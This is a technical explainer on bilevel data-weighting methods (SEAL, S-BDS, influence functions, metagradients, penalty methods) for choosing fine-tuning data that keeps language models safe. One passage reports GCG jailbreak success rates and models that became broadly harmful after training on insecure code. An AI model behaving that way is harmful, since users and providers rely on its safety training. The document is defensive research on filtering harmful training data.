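| SEAL, Orca mixture, Llama 3.1 | 14.37% | 42.15% | 64.16% | 0.9330 | 20.62% |
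| S-BDS, Orca mixture, Llama 3.1 | 3.62% | 13.48% | 36.61% | 0.9903 | 78.25% |
| S-BDS, medical data, Llama 3.1 | 2.20% | 9.09% | 29.99% | 0.9957 | 91.43% |
| S-BDS, medical data, Qwen3 | 2.20% | 9.02% | 29.90% | 0.9959 | 91.67% |

With SEAL, the top 5% of examples have on average more than eight times the uniform weight. Normalised entropy makes this concentration look mild, because dividing by $\log N$ compresses the differences when $N$ is large. Effective sample size responds much more strongly to a few large weights, and for SEAL's ranker it is only about a fifth of the number of candidates.

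### The entropy term

S-BDS spreads the weights by adding $\lambda\mathcal R(\omega)$ to the quantity that the ranker minimizes, where

$$\mathcal R(\omega)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log p_i$$

is the negative of the entropy. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the shares to a uniform distribution, minus the constant $\log N$. Minimizing it therefore pulls the shares towards equality, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Shi and colleagues use $\lambda=1$.

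The gradient follows from two derivatives. Changing $p_i$ alone changes $\mathcal R$ at the rate $\log p_i+1$, and the softmax gives $\partial p_i/\partial\omega_k=p_i(\mathbf{1}[i=k]-p_k)$. Combining them gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial\mathcal R}{\partial\omega_k}
&=\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\log p_i+1)\,p_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=k]-p_k)\\
&=p_k(\log p_k+1)-p_k(\mathcal R+1)\\
&=p_k(\log p_k-\mathcal R).
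\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the fact that the shares add up to 1. Since $\mathcal R$ is the weighted average of the log shares, the gradient is positive for examples whose log share is above that average and negative for those below it. In the four-example case, it is about 0.41 for the large share and −0.14 for each small one, so gradient descent lowers the first parameter and raises the other three.

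The factor $p_k$ appears here too, so the entropy term has little effect on an example whose share is already close to zero. It is better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one, and it works mostly by lowering the dominant parameters. It adds little computation because it uses only the shares that the softmax has already computed and needs no extra pass through the language model.

Suppose that, for a fixed model, the objective without the entropy term is $\sum_i p_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is the amount that each unit of weight on example $i$ adds to the objective. Minimizing this sum alone gives all the weight to the example with the smallest $a_i$ and leaves the others tied at zero. With the entropy term, the best weights are proportional to $e^{-a_i/\lambda}$, so every example gets a positive weight, and examples with smaller $a_i$ get larger weights. If $\lambda$ is very large, the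 weights are almost equal, and small random errors could decide their order.

### Why an 80% cut is sensitive

SEAL and S-BDS use the weights only to select the top 80% of candidates for the final fine-tuning, which is unweighted. The cut therefore depends on the order of examples near the bottom of the list, where a concentrated ranker puts the least weight. Concentration would matter less if the weighted model were the final product, because a few excellent examples might deserve most of the weight.

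Shi and colleagues argue that the ranking becomes unreliable there because the weights are too close to zero to distinguish properly. Sorting still produces an order unless rounding makes some weights identical, but the order may mean little. Swapping weights of 0.001 and 0.002 between two examples hardly changes the model that the inner loop produces, so the outer objective gives almost no evidence about which should rank higher. The factor $\sigma_k$ then makes errors slow to correct, and there are few chances to correct them. S-BDS makes three passes over the candidates, and its settings suggest that the candidate losses have a coefficient of zero during the first, so each example's own loss would affect its parameter only about twice.

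Even if the ranking is perfect, keeping only the top-ranked examples and weighting them equally discards how much weight each should get. In the toy problem, shares of 0.75 and 0.25 bring the safe loss to zero. Keeping both examples with equal weight moves the model to $\theta=0$, and keeping only the top one moves it to $\theta=1$, with a safe loss of 0.25 in both cases.

The measurements support the claim that SEAL's weights are concentrated, but they are weaker evidence that its 80% cut is unreliable. On the Orca mixture, the bottom 80% of examples hold 35.84% of the total weight, so their average weight is 0.45, compared with 0.79 under S-BDS. Many individual weights could be far lower, but the average is not close to zero. Shi and colleagues plot SEAL's weights on the medical data, where they report that S-BDS produces safer models than SEAL, but they don't give the same concentration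 figures there.

They also used a single random seed, so the results do not show whether either ranker would choose the same examples twice. Repeating the training with several seeds and comparing the selections would test this. Two random selections of 80% of the data would share about 80% of their examples, so a reliable ranker's selections should overlap by much more than that.

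## How does one calculate what an example's weight does to safety?

To update its weights, a ranker needs $g_j$, the derivative of the outer objective with respect to the weight of example $j$. If $g_j$ is positive, giving the example slightly more weight would produce a fine-tuned model with a higher loss on the safe set. The weight affects the safe loss only indirectly, by changing the inner loop and therefore the model it produces. An exact formula for this effect exists, but it is impractical to evaluate for a model with billions of parameters, so the usable methods all approximate it.

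### The exact hypergradient

The formula is simplest in terms of the shares $p_j=\sigma_j/N$, which turn the candidate loss into $\sum_j p_j\,\ell(\theta;c_j)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dL_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*)}{dp_j}=\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*)^\top\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dp_j}.$$

Ordinary backpropagation gives the safe-loss gradient $\nabla L_{\text{safe}}$. The other factor describes how the trained model moves when one share changes, which seems to require retraining. The implicit function theorem avoids this by using the fact that the gradient of the inner loss is zero at its minimum:

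$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*;c_k)=0.$$

After a small change in $p_j$, retraining would bring the model to a new minimum, where the equation still holds. The left-hand side therefore has a derivative of zero with respect to $p_j$. The share affects it directly, as the coefficient of $\nabla\ell(\theta^*;c_j)$, and also through $\theta^*$, so

$$\nabla\ell(\theta^*;c_j)+H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dp_j}=0,\qquad H=\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k\,\nabla^2\ell(\theta^*;c_k).$$

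The matrix $H$ is the Hessian of the inner loss, which contains its second derivatives. Solving for $d\theta^*/dp_j$ and substituting gives

$$\frac{dL_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*)}{dp_j}=-\,\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*;c_j).$$

Dividing by $N$ gives $g_j$, and the softmax derivative then converts the $g_j$ into a gradient for the ranker's parameters.

The example's gradient, on the right, is the direction in which its loss rises fastest. Giving the example more weight pushes the model in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the trained model's parameters. They move little in directions where the inner loss curves steeply, because moving would quickly raise the loss on the other candidates, and they move further in flatter directions. Multiplying by the safe-loss gradient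 then shows whether the change makes the safe answers more or less probable.

The formula assumes that the inner loop has reached a minimum and that the Hessian has an inverse, but neither is likely for a language model. Fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes over the data, before the loss reaches a minimum. A large model can also fit the same data with many parameter settings, so the loss has no curvature in some directions and the Hessian has no inverse. If the model could fit every candidate example perfectly, each example's gradient would be zero at the solution, and small changes in positive weights would not affect which models solve the inner loop.

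### Three examples worked by hand

Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its safe loss is $(a-1)^2/2$. The candidate set contains three examples, each with a share of 1/3, and the inner loop ends at $a=0$, $b=2$. The safe-loss gradient at that point is $(-1,0)$. The Hessian of the inner loss is diagonal, with a curvature of 2/3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$.

| Example | Loss function | Loss at the solution | Gradient at the solution | Exact derivative of the safe loss |
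|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | $((a-1)^2+(b-1)^2)/2$ | 1 | $(-1,\,1)$ | −1.5 |
| Harmful | $((a+1)^2+(b-1)^2)/2$ | 1 | $(1,\,1)$ | +1.5 |
| Hard but harmless | $(b-4)^2/2$ | 2 | $(0,\,-2)$ | 0 |

For the harmful example, the formula gives $-(-1)\times1.5\times1=1.5$, where the factor 1.5 is the inverse of the curvature 2/3. More weight on this example moves $a$ towards −1, away from the safe value of 1. The hard example has the highest loss, but more weight on it changes only $b$, which does not affect the safe loss. The helpful and harmful examples have equal losses, so a rule based only on losses could not distinguish them.

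Statisticians call this derivative the influence function. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses it to predict how a model's output would change if some of its training data were missing. The method multiplies each example's derivative by the change in its weight and adds up the results. In the toy case, removing the harmful example changes its share by −1/3, so the predicted change in the safe loss is −0.5. The safe loss does fall from 0.5 to 0. Removing the helpful example is predicted to raise it by 0.5, but the actual increase is 1.5, because training on the remaining examples moves $a$ all the way to −1.

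The derivative predicts the effect of small changes in weight but can be badly wrong about large ones. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions were nearly perfect when they removed 1% of the training data but became less accurate as the fraction approached 20%. SEAL and S-BDS finish by discarding 20% of the candidates, so even an exact derivative would not guarantee the best selection.

### What each approximation gives up

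| Method | What it drops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate implicit differentiation | Part of the inverse Hessian, and any gap between the trained model and a true minimum | Repeated multiplication by the Hessian |
| Unrolled training steps | The effect of weights on any steps outside the unrolled window | Saved or recomputed training states, and second derivatives |
| One-step gradient products | Curvature and all later training | One gradient per candidate |
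| Finite differences of trained models | Accuracy, if the change in weight is large or training is noisy | One extra training run per weight |

### Approximate implicit differentiation

The Hessian has one row and one column for every trainable parameter, so it has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries when all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model are trained. LoRA trains fewer parameters, but the Hessian for just one pair of its thin matrices, with 262,144 numbers in total, would still have about 69 billion entries, and a model has many such pairs.

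Approximate implicit differentiation never writes the matrix down. It looks for the vector $v$ that satisfies $Hv=\nabla L_{\text{safe}}$, after which each candidate's derivative is just $-v^\top\nabla\ell(\theta^*;c_j)$. One calculation of $v$ serves the whole candidate set. The algorithm finds $v$ by repeatedly multiplying a trial vector by $H$, and automatic differentiation can do each multiplication without forming $H$. One version uses the first $K$ terms of a series:

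$$H^{-1}\approx\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(I-\eta H)^k,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive step size. In the toy case with $\eta=0.5$, two terms give 0.83 for the harmful example and ten give 1.47, close to the exact 1.5. Convergence is much slower in directions with little curvature, and large models have many of these.

Each multiplication by $H$ requires differentiating a gradient, so the computer must store the intermediate results of the gradient calculation as well as those of the loss calculation. Shen and colleagues cite this memory use as a reason SEAL uses a penalty method, which needs only first derivatives.

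Variants that need less compute simplify the Hessian or compress the gradients, and they can lose most of the information. Ilyas and Engstrom tested two of the best known, EK-FAC and TRAK. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on three instruction data sets, removed random 1% subsets, retrained, and compared predicted losses with actual ones. Predictions from the exact derivative through training had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while those from EK-FAC and TRAK were no better than guessing. The comparison somewhat favours the exact method, since retraining kept the same random choices and the older methods predict an average over many runs. Still, predictions with a correlation near zero are a poor basis for deciding which examples to keep.

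### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolling treats training itself as one long calculation and differentiates through its steps. With gradient descent, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t;c_k).$$

Changing $p_j$ affects every step, and each of these effects passes through all the later steps. After $T$ steps, the total is

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{dp_j}=-\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(I-\eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{t+1})\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t;c_j),$$

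where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the inner loss at step $t$. For the last step, the product in brackets is empty and equals 1. If the model starts at the inner solution and the curvature is constant, this sum equals the series above, so unrolling two steps in the toy case also gives 0.83. Its advantage is that training need not reach a minimum, because the formula differentiates the steps that the optimizer actually took. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) uses the common name for a gradient through a whole training procedure, the metagradient.

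A program usually computes the metagradient backwards, from the final model to the first training step, so it needs the model's states in reverse order. For a model with 8 billion trainable parameters, each Adam optimizer state contains 24 billion numbers, or 96 gigabytes at four bytes each. Storing a thousand states would take 96 terabytes. LoRA makes the states far smaller, but every step still requires derivatives through the full network.

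*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reduced the storage with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and reruns parts of training to recover the others. With 1,024 steps, keeping around 20 states would require 11 runs' worth of training, and keeping around 64 would require three. Ilyas and Engstrom say that, in practice, computing one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

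The method reportedly takes a lot of compute when there are many test examples, because each one needs its own metagradient. Ranking candidates by their effect on safety needs only one, because the safe examples' losses are averaged into a single number. That metagradient gives the effect of every candidate's weight on the average loss. But the derivative changes whenever the weights do, so it has to be recomputed after each update. A hundred updates, each differentiating through a full training run, would take as much compute as 300 to 500 ordinary fine-tunings.

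Long runs can also make the derivative useless. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often produced infinite metagradients, and they had to adjust the model and its training to get usable ones. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, encountered the same problem when training an 86-million-parameter model to do arithmetic. The running derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$ over the 30,518 steps. By the end, 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite. Clipping the derivative kept the scores finite, but they correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with the results of retraining.

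Short windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues unrolled four 100-step windows from different points in the training of a 152-million-parameter model. The median correlation with retraining was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three.

These accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings of the same blocks of text correlated across runs at only −0.01 to 0.09. This is a serious concern for SEAL and S-BDS, which learn a ranking in one training run and use it to choose data for another. Patterns for whole types of data did carry over, such as the strong effects of worked examples. The evidence comes from small models learning arithmetic from scratch, so it may exaggerate the problem for fine-tuning, where runs are shorter and start from the same pretrained model.

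Researchers have not settled how long the window should be. Calian and colleagues unrolled two steps to train DataRater and found that four or eight gave very similar results. They averaged updates from eight language models and periodically restarted those models, which helps to stabilize the derivative. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, typically unrolled 5 to 10% of a training run and reported significantly worse performance with windows of only a few steps. The findings could both be right if longer windows help only well beyond eight steps, but the difference may also arise because the two groups worked on different tasks.

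### One-step gradient products

The cheapest version keeps a single training step. Apart from the step size, which scales every score equally, the derivative becomes

$$-\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(\theta_t;c_j).$$

An example gets a negative score, which is favourable, when training on it would also lower the safe loss. Ren and colleagues used this rule for image classification, looking one training step ahead. It requires only a gradient for the safe set and one for each candidate, with no second derivatives.

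In the toy case, the products are −1, +1 and 0, so they put the examples in the right order. They can get the order wrong when the directions have different curvatures. If the safe loss were $((a-1)^2+(b-2.4)^2)/2$, the exact derivatives would be −1.1 for the helpful example, +1.9 for the harmful one and −0.8 for the hard one, while the products would be −0.6, +1.4 and −0.8. A provider that kept only the example with the lowest product would choose the hard one, although extra weight on the helpful one would lower the safe loss more.

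*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applies this shortcut to safety. It scores each training example by how closely its gradient matches those of unsafe responses. It drops the inverse Hessian because it needs only a ranking, not an estimate of how much the loss would change. To save time, it compresses the gradients and uses only the last four blocks of the network. Scoring all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public collection for training chat models, took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

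The researchers removed the 20% of examples that best matched the unsafe responses and trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. Compared with training on all the data, this reduced the success rate of GCG attacks by up to 22%. GCG is an automated method that searches for text to append to a harmful request. The filter did better than a language model acting as judge and an earlier gradient-based filter, and it largely preserved the models' other abilities. The scores come from a fixed formula, so the experiment did not test learned weights, but the filter is a strong baseline for them and takes little compute.

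Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients can connect harmless-looking data with harmful behaviour. They took models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure computer code, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by comparing their gradients with those of the models' harmful answers. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. These models had already trained on the insecure code, whereas a provider would need to identify it before training.

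Lee and colleagues obtained a much less favourable result for gradient products. In their arithmetic experiments, products from a single checkpoint had almost no correlation with the effects of removing data, while unrolled scores for the same removals had correlations of 0.57 to 0.99. The two results are compatible because predicting the effect of removing a random subset requires accurate scores for many ordinary examples, while a filter can succeed if the fifth of the data it removes is worse on average than the rest. Gradient products may therefore be good enough for coarse filtering but a poor guide to whether a particular example is harmful.

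### Finite differences and LeGo-BiO

The most direct approximation is to change one weight slightly, train again and see how the model has moved:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{safe}}}{dp_j}\approx\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*)^\top\,\frac{\theta^*(p+\epsilon e_j)-\theta^*(p)}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $e_j$ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position $j$, and $\epsilon$ is the change in the weight. In the toy case, raising the helpful example's weight by 0.1 moves $a$ from 0 to about 0.130, which gives an estimate of −1.30. A change of 0.01 gives −1.48, closer to the exact −1.5. In real training, though, the two runs also differ by chance, and dividing by a small $\epsilon$ magnifies that difference.

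*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) introduces LeGo-BiO, a method based on this idea. It treats the inner loop as a black box that takes weights and returns a trained model, so it needs neither the formula for the inner loss nor its derivatives. It still calculates the gradient of the outer objective directly, which should be less noisy than estimating the whole effect from differences in the outer loss. A provider could use LeGo-BiO with training software or an outside service that it cannot inspect, but only if it can obtain the trained parameters and not just the model's answers.

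Qiu and colleagues tested LeGo-BiO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with HH-RLHF, the collection of preferred and rejected replies. In the training data, the preferred replies shared one weight and the rejected replies shared another. The outer objective was the loss on a validation set of preferred replies, so a successful method should shift weight towards the preferred group. The inner loop fine-tuned the model with rank-8 LoRA.

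The three comparison methods had full access to the inner loss and its derivatives. LeGo-BiO reached a similar loss to all three and converged substantially faster than two of them. Qiu and colleagues attribute the speed to more accurate inner solutions. The results show that finite differences can work on a language model when there are very few weights. They provide little evidence about safety, because the researchers reported neither a refusal rate nor an attack success rate. The method also didn't have to find harmful examples, since the preference labels had already sorted the data into two groups.

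The same procedure would take too much computation for individual examples. Each round of updates requires one more trained model than there are weights, so two weights require three models, but SEAL's 112,000 candidates would require 112,001. Qiu and colleagues suggest updating a few randomly chosen weights at a time or controlling the weights with a smaller set of parameters. Their convergence guarantee includes an error that grows with the number of weights and with the square of the error in the inner solutions. The guarantee also assumes that the inner loop has a unique solution, which is doubtful for a large language model.

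### Long-run gradients without a safety objective

No published work appears to have used gradients through long training runs to minimize a safety loss. Calian and colleagues used them to reduce the loss on held-out pretraining text, and Engstrom and colleagues used them to improve general ability. When Engstrom and colleagues selected instruction data for Gemma-2B, accuracy on MMLU rose from 41.2% with all the data to 42.5%, compared with 41.8% for LESS, which selects data by gradient similarity. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, their method raised accuracy from 35.2% to 36.7%, and LESS produced no gain.

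Those gains came with signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising because the researchers adjusted 270,679 example counts to suit only a handful of target examples. A ranker with one parameter per candidate could overfit a small safe set in the same way. A more accurate hypergradient would not prevent this and might even help the ranker fit quirks of the safe answers.

The work by Driss and colleagues is closer to safety training, since they weighted human preference data for a reward model, which scores replies by how much people would prefer them. The outer objective was the reward model's loss on either ordinary users' preferences between replies to selected sophisticated, specialised prompts or preferences between replies to science, mathematics and coding questions. For the technical questions, learning weights for 155,577 preference pairs gave a test loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619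 for TRAK, the best of the older selection methods they tried.

The weights that Driss and colleagues learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved reward models with up to 7 billion. Differences between the tests may explain why Lee and colleagues found poor transfer between models. Driss and colleagues updated the weights over repeated training runs, which could average out the chance effects of any one run, and their data varied widely in quality and subject. They got similar results when they replaced the separate weights with a simple function of each example's text embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content). This suggests that much of the gain came from broad features of the text, which should transfer more easily than the effects of individual examples.

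They also tested how best to divide a limited supply of trusted data. At every budget, reserving 250 preference pairs for the outer objective and training on the rest worked better than using all the data for ordinary training, as in direct mixing. A provider with a set of trusted refusals faces the same choice and could run the same comparison, measuring attack success.

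## How do penalty methods avoid second derivatives?

The exact hypergradient contains the Hessian because the data weights affect the safe loss only by changing the trained model. A penalty method optimizes the model and the data weights together, so it never has to calculate that change. The model no longer has to solve the inner problem exactly, but the objective includes a penalty for falling short. Shen and colleagues built SEAL on this idea.

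### The penalty

The charge is the amount by which the model's weighted candidate loss exceeds the lowest loss that any model could reach with the same weights:

$$P(\theta,\omega)=L_{\text{cand}}(\theta,\omega)-\min_{\theta'}L_{\text{cand}}(\theta',\omega).$$

It is zero when $\theta$ solves the inner loop and positive otherwise. SEAL combines it with the safe loss, using a strength $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

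$$\min_{\theta,\,\omega}\;(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\gamma\,P(\theta,\omega).$$

When $\gamma$ is small, the model can lower this objective by fitting the safe answers, even if it fits the candidates poorly. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, a poor fit to the candidates raises the objective more than a better fit to the safe answers lowers it. The model then stays close to the inner solution, and changing the weights is the only way to lower the safe loss.

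Another natural penalty is the squared length of the inner loss's gradient, which is also zero at a solution. But differentiating it requires second derivatives, and it can lead the optimizer to a wrong solution. *On Penalty-based Bilevel Gradient Descent Method* (Shen, Xiao and Chen, 2023) gives an example with a single variable $y$, an inner loss of $y^2+2\sin^2y$ and an outer loss of $\sin^2(y-2\pi/3)$. The only inner solution is $y=0$. With the squared gradient as the penalty, $y=2\pi/3$ is a local minimum of the combined objective at any penalty strength, so gradient descent can get stuck there. With the loss difference as the penalty, the paper's algorithm converged to $y=0$.

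### Differentiating a minimum

The penalty contains a minimum that changes with the weights, so it seems to raise the old problem again. Danskin's theorem solves it. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model that minimizes the weighted candidate loss. By the chain rule, the derivative of the minimum is

$$\nabla_\omega L_{\text{cand}}(\hat\theta,\omega)+\left(\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\omega}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cand}}(\hat\theta,\omega).$$

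The last gradient is zero because $\hat\theta$ is at a minimum, so the unknown movement $d\hat\theta/d\omega$ drops out. What remains is easy to compute:

$$\nabla_\omega\min_{\theta'}L_{\text{cand}}(\theta',\omega)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(\hat\theta;c_j)\,\nabla\sigma_j(\omega).$$

In the toy case with a helpful, a harmful and a hard but harmless example, the inner solution is $a=0$, $b=2$, where the harmful example has a loss of 1. The theorem therefore predicts that raising its share by 0.01 will raise the minimum by 0.01. The actual increase after retraining is 0.0099, even though retraining changes the model's parameters. This shortcut does not work for the safe loss, because its gradient is not zero at the inner solution.

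The penalty's derivative with respect to the weights is now a difference between two losses:

$$\nabla_\omega P(\theta,\omega)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[\ell(\theta;c_j)-\ell(\hat\theta;c_j)\big]\nabla\sigma_j(\omega).$$

The formula for the safe loss doesn't contain the weights, so the safe loss adds nothing to this gradient. *Beyond Value Functions* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a faster method that leaves out the penalty's gradient when updating the outer variables. The paper notes that this method cannot work for data cleaning, where the penalty's gradient contains all the information about the weights.

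### SEAL's three updates

SEAL's full algorithm trains two copies of the safety-trained model alongside the ranker. At each step it draws a safe example $s_i$ and a candidate $c_j$, and then updates the main model $\theta$, the auxiliary model $\hat\theta$ and the ranker's parameters $\omega$ in turn:

$$\begin{aligned}
\theta &\leftarrow \theta-\beta\big[(1-\gamma)\nabla\ell(\theta;s_i)+\gamma\,\sigma_j(\omega)\nabla\ell(\theta;c_j)\big],\\
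\hat\theta &\leftarrow \hat\theta-\beta\,\sigma_j(\omega)\nabla\ell(\hat\theta;c_j),\\
\omega &\leftarrow \omega-\alpha\big[\ell(\theta;c_j)-\ell(\hat\theta;c_j)\big]\nabla\sigma_j(\omega).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The ranker's update uses the two models as they were at the start of the step. The main model trains on both kinds of data, while the auxiliary model trains only on the weighted candidates and so approximates the inner solution.

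The difference in square brackets in the last line is the loss gap. If it is positive, the main model fits the candidate worse than the auxiliary model does. When both models have finished training, only the safe set can explain this, so fitting the safe answers must have made the candidate's answer less probable. The candidate conflicts with the safe set, and the update lowers its weight. If the gap is negative, the safe answers helped the main model fit the candidate, and the update raises the candidate's weight.

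In the toy case with $\gamma=0.5$, if we leave out the common factor $1/N$, the main model settles at $a=0.6$, $b=2$. The safe loss pulls $a$ from 0 towards 1 but has no effect on $b$.

| Example | Loss, main model | Loss, auxiliary model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.58 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Harmful | 1.78 | 1 | +0.78 |
| Hard but harmless | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The hard example has the highest loss under both models, but subtracting one loss from the other cancels that effect. With softmax weights, each parameter's update depends on how far its example's gap is from the weighted average gap, which is 0.12 here. An update over all three examples changes the parameters by $+0.18\alpha$, $-0.22\alpha$ and $+0.04\alpha$, so the harmful example's parameter falls and the hard example's barely changes.

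The auxiliary model adds a second forward and backward pass for every candidate and needs its own trainable parameters. With LoRA, the extra memory can be small because the two models can share the frozen weights. Shen and colleagues train only 6.9 million parameters for Llama 3 8B. If all the parameters are trainable, however, the auxiliary model is a complete second language model.

### Why the gap approximates the hypergradient

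It may seem odd that the main model's loss on a candidate can reveal how that candidate affects the safe loss, since the influence runs in the opposite direction. The explanation is that the Hessian is symmetric. Write $\rho=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ for the strength of the penalty relative to the safe loss. With the weights fixed, the main model minimizes the candidate loss plus $1/\rho$ times the safe loss. If $\rho$ is large, this small addition moves it away from the auxiliary model by about $-H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{safe}}/\rho$. Its loss on $c_j$ changes accordingly, and multiplying by $\rho$ gives

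$$\rho\,\big[\ell(\theta;c_j)-\ell(\hat\theta;c_j)\big]\approx-\nabla\ell(\hat\theta;c_j)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\hat\theta).$$

The right-hand side is the exact derivative of the safe loss with respect to the example's share. The algorithm obtains it without forming $H$, because training the two models replaces inverting $H$.

*Faster Gradient Methods for Highly-Smooth Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this calculation as a finite difference. LeGo-BiO also uses finite differences, but it needs an extra trained model for every weight. The penalty method instead adds a small multiple of the safe loss to the inner loop's loss and measures the effect on every candidate at once, so it needs only two models.

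Like any finite difference, it is accurate only when the change is small, which here means a strong penalty. Kwon, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, proved that the error is at most a constant divided by $\rho$ when the inner loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). The toy case fits this pattern:

| $\gamma$ | $\rho$ | Main model's $a$ | Helpful, gap × $\rho$ | Harmful, gap × $\rho$ |
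|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.42 | +0.78 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.14 | −1.19 | +1.38 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | −1.47 | +1.49 |
| Exact derivative | | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Chen and colleagues reduce the error by replacing the auxiliary model with one that trains on the candidates while moving away from the safe data. At $\gamma=0.9$ this changes the two estimates to −1.59 and +1.50. For a language model, this would mean deliberately training the auxiliary model to make the safe answers less probable. The loss on those answers has no upper limit, so the method could become unstable unless the training against them were weak.

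### The strength schedule

A very strong penalty makes the combined objective steep, which forces the optimizer to take small steps. Kwon and colleagues therefore start with a weak penalty and strengthen it during training, so that the error shrinks towards zero. If the penalty grows too quickly, the shrinking steps slow the algorithm down.

SEAL also trains the model mainly on the safe set at first and then increases $\gamma$, but $\gamma$ stays small. For Llama 3, Shen and colleagues started at 0 and added 0.03 per epoch (a full pass over the candidates) for three epochs, so $\gamma$ never exceeded 0.09. For the other models they added 0.02 per epoch. These settings come from experiments with the memory-saving version, which drops the auxiliary model, but they are the only published schedule for SEAL. At $\gamma=0.09$ the safe loss counts about ten times as much as the penalty, whereas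 the theory requires the penalty to dominate.

A weak penalty can put the examples in the wrong order, which is a bigger problem than a uniform error in the size of the gaps, because the step size could make up for the latter. For example, the one-step gradient products were misleading for the toy safe loss $((a-1)^2+(b-2.4)^2)/2$. Its exact derivatives for the helpful, harmful and hard examples were −1.1, +1.9 and −0.8. With $\gamma=0.09$ the gaps are −0.07, +1.81 and −0.66, so the hard example gains the most weight instead of the helpful one. With $\gamma=0.9$ the order is correct. The harmful example comes last with either value of $\gamma$, which matters most for a filter.

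### When the two problems agree

Shen and colleagues write that, under suitable conditions, any solution of the penalised problem solves the original one. The theorem they rely on, by Shen, Xiao and Chen, is somewhat weaker. It concerns a relaxed version of the original problem, in which the model's inner loss may exceed the minimum by a tolerance $\delta$. Every local solution of the penalised problem is a local solution of this relaxed problem if three conditions hold:

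- Small changes in the model's parameters change the outer loss by at most $L$ times the size of the change.
- The inner loss has a gradient that varies smoothly, and it satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality

$$\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cand}}\|^2\ \ge\ \frac1\mu\Big(L_{\text{cand}}-\min_{\theta'}L_{\text{cand}}\Big)$$

  for some constant $\mu>0$.
- The penalty is strong enough, with $\rho\ge L\sqrt{3\mu/\delta}$.

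Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 therefore takes a penalty ten times as strong. Shen, Xiao and Chen show that this rate cannot be improved in general, using an example with an outer loss of $y$ and an inner loss of $y^2$. The true solution is $y=0$, and the penalised solution is $y=-1/(2\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the penalty strength. Setting $\rho$ to 100 gives −0.005, but setting it to 0.1, about the most that SEAL used, gives −5.

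The condition on the outer loss is plausible for a language model, at least in the small region that fine-tuning explores. The PL inequality is more doubtful. It allows the inner loss to have many minimizers, which suits a large model, and Danskin's formula then gives the same gradient at any of them. But it also implies that every stationary point of the inner loss is a global minimum. Theorists have found that very large networks can satisfy the inequality for some losses, but the loss used in fine-tuning is a problem when the model can fit the data almost perfectly. If the probability of a wrong token is a small number $q$, the loss is about $q$, but the squared gradient with respect to the network's final scores is proportional to $q^2$. The ratio of the squared gradient to the loss therefore shrinks to zero as the fit improves, so no fixed $\mu$ satisfies the inequality for every $q$.

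The closest result for transformers comes from Xiao and colleagues, who proved that a penalty method without an auxiliary model can reach a near-optimal solution. Their proof covers a one-layer transformer and assumes that it can fit every example perfectly. It also requires the vocabulary to be at least as large as the total number of examples in both data sets times the response length. SEAL's two sets contain 224,000 examples, so Llama 3, with its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, would fail this condition even if every response were one token long.

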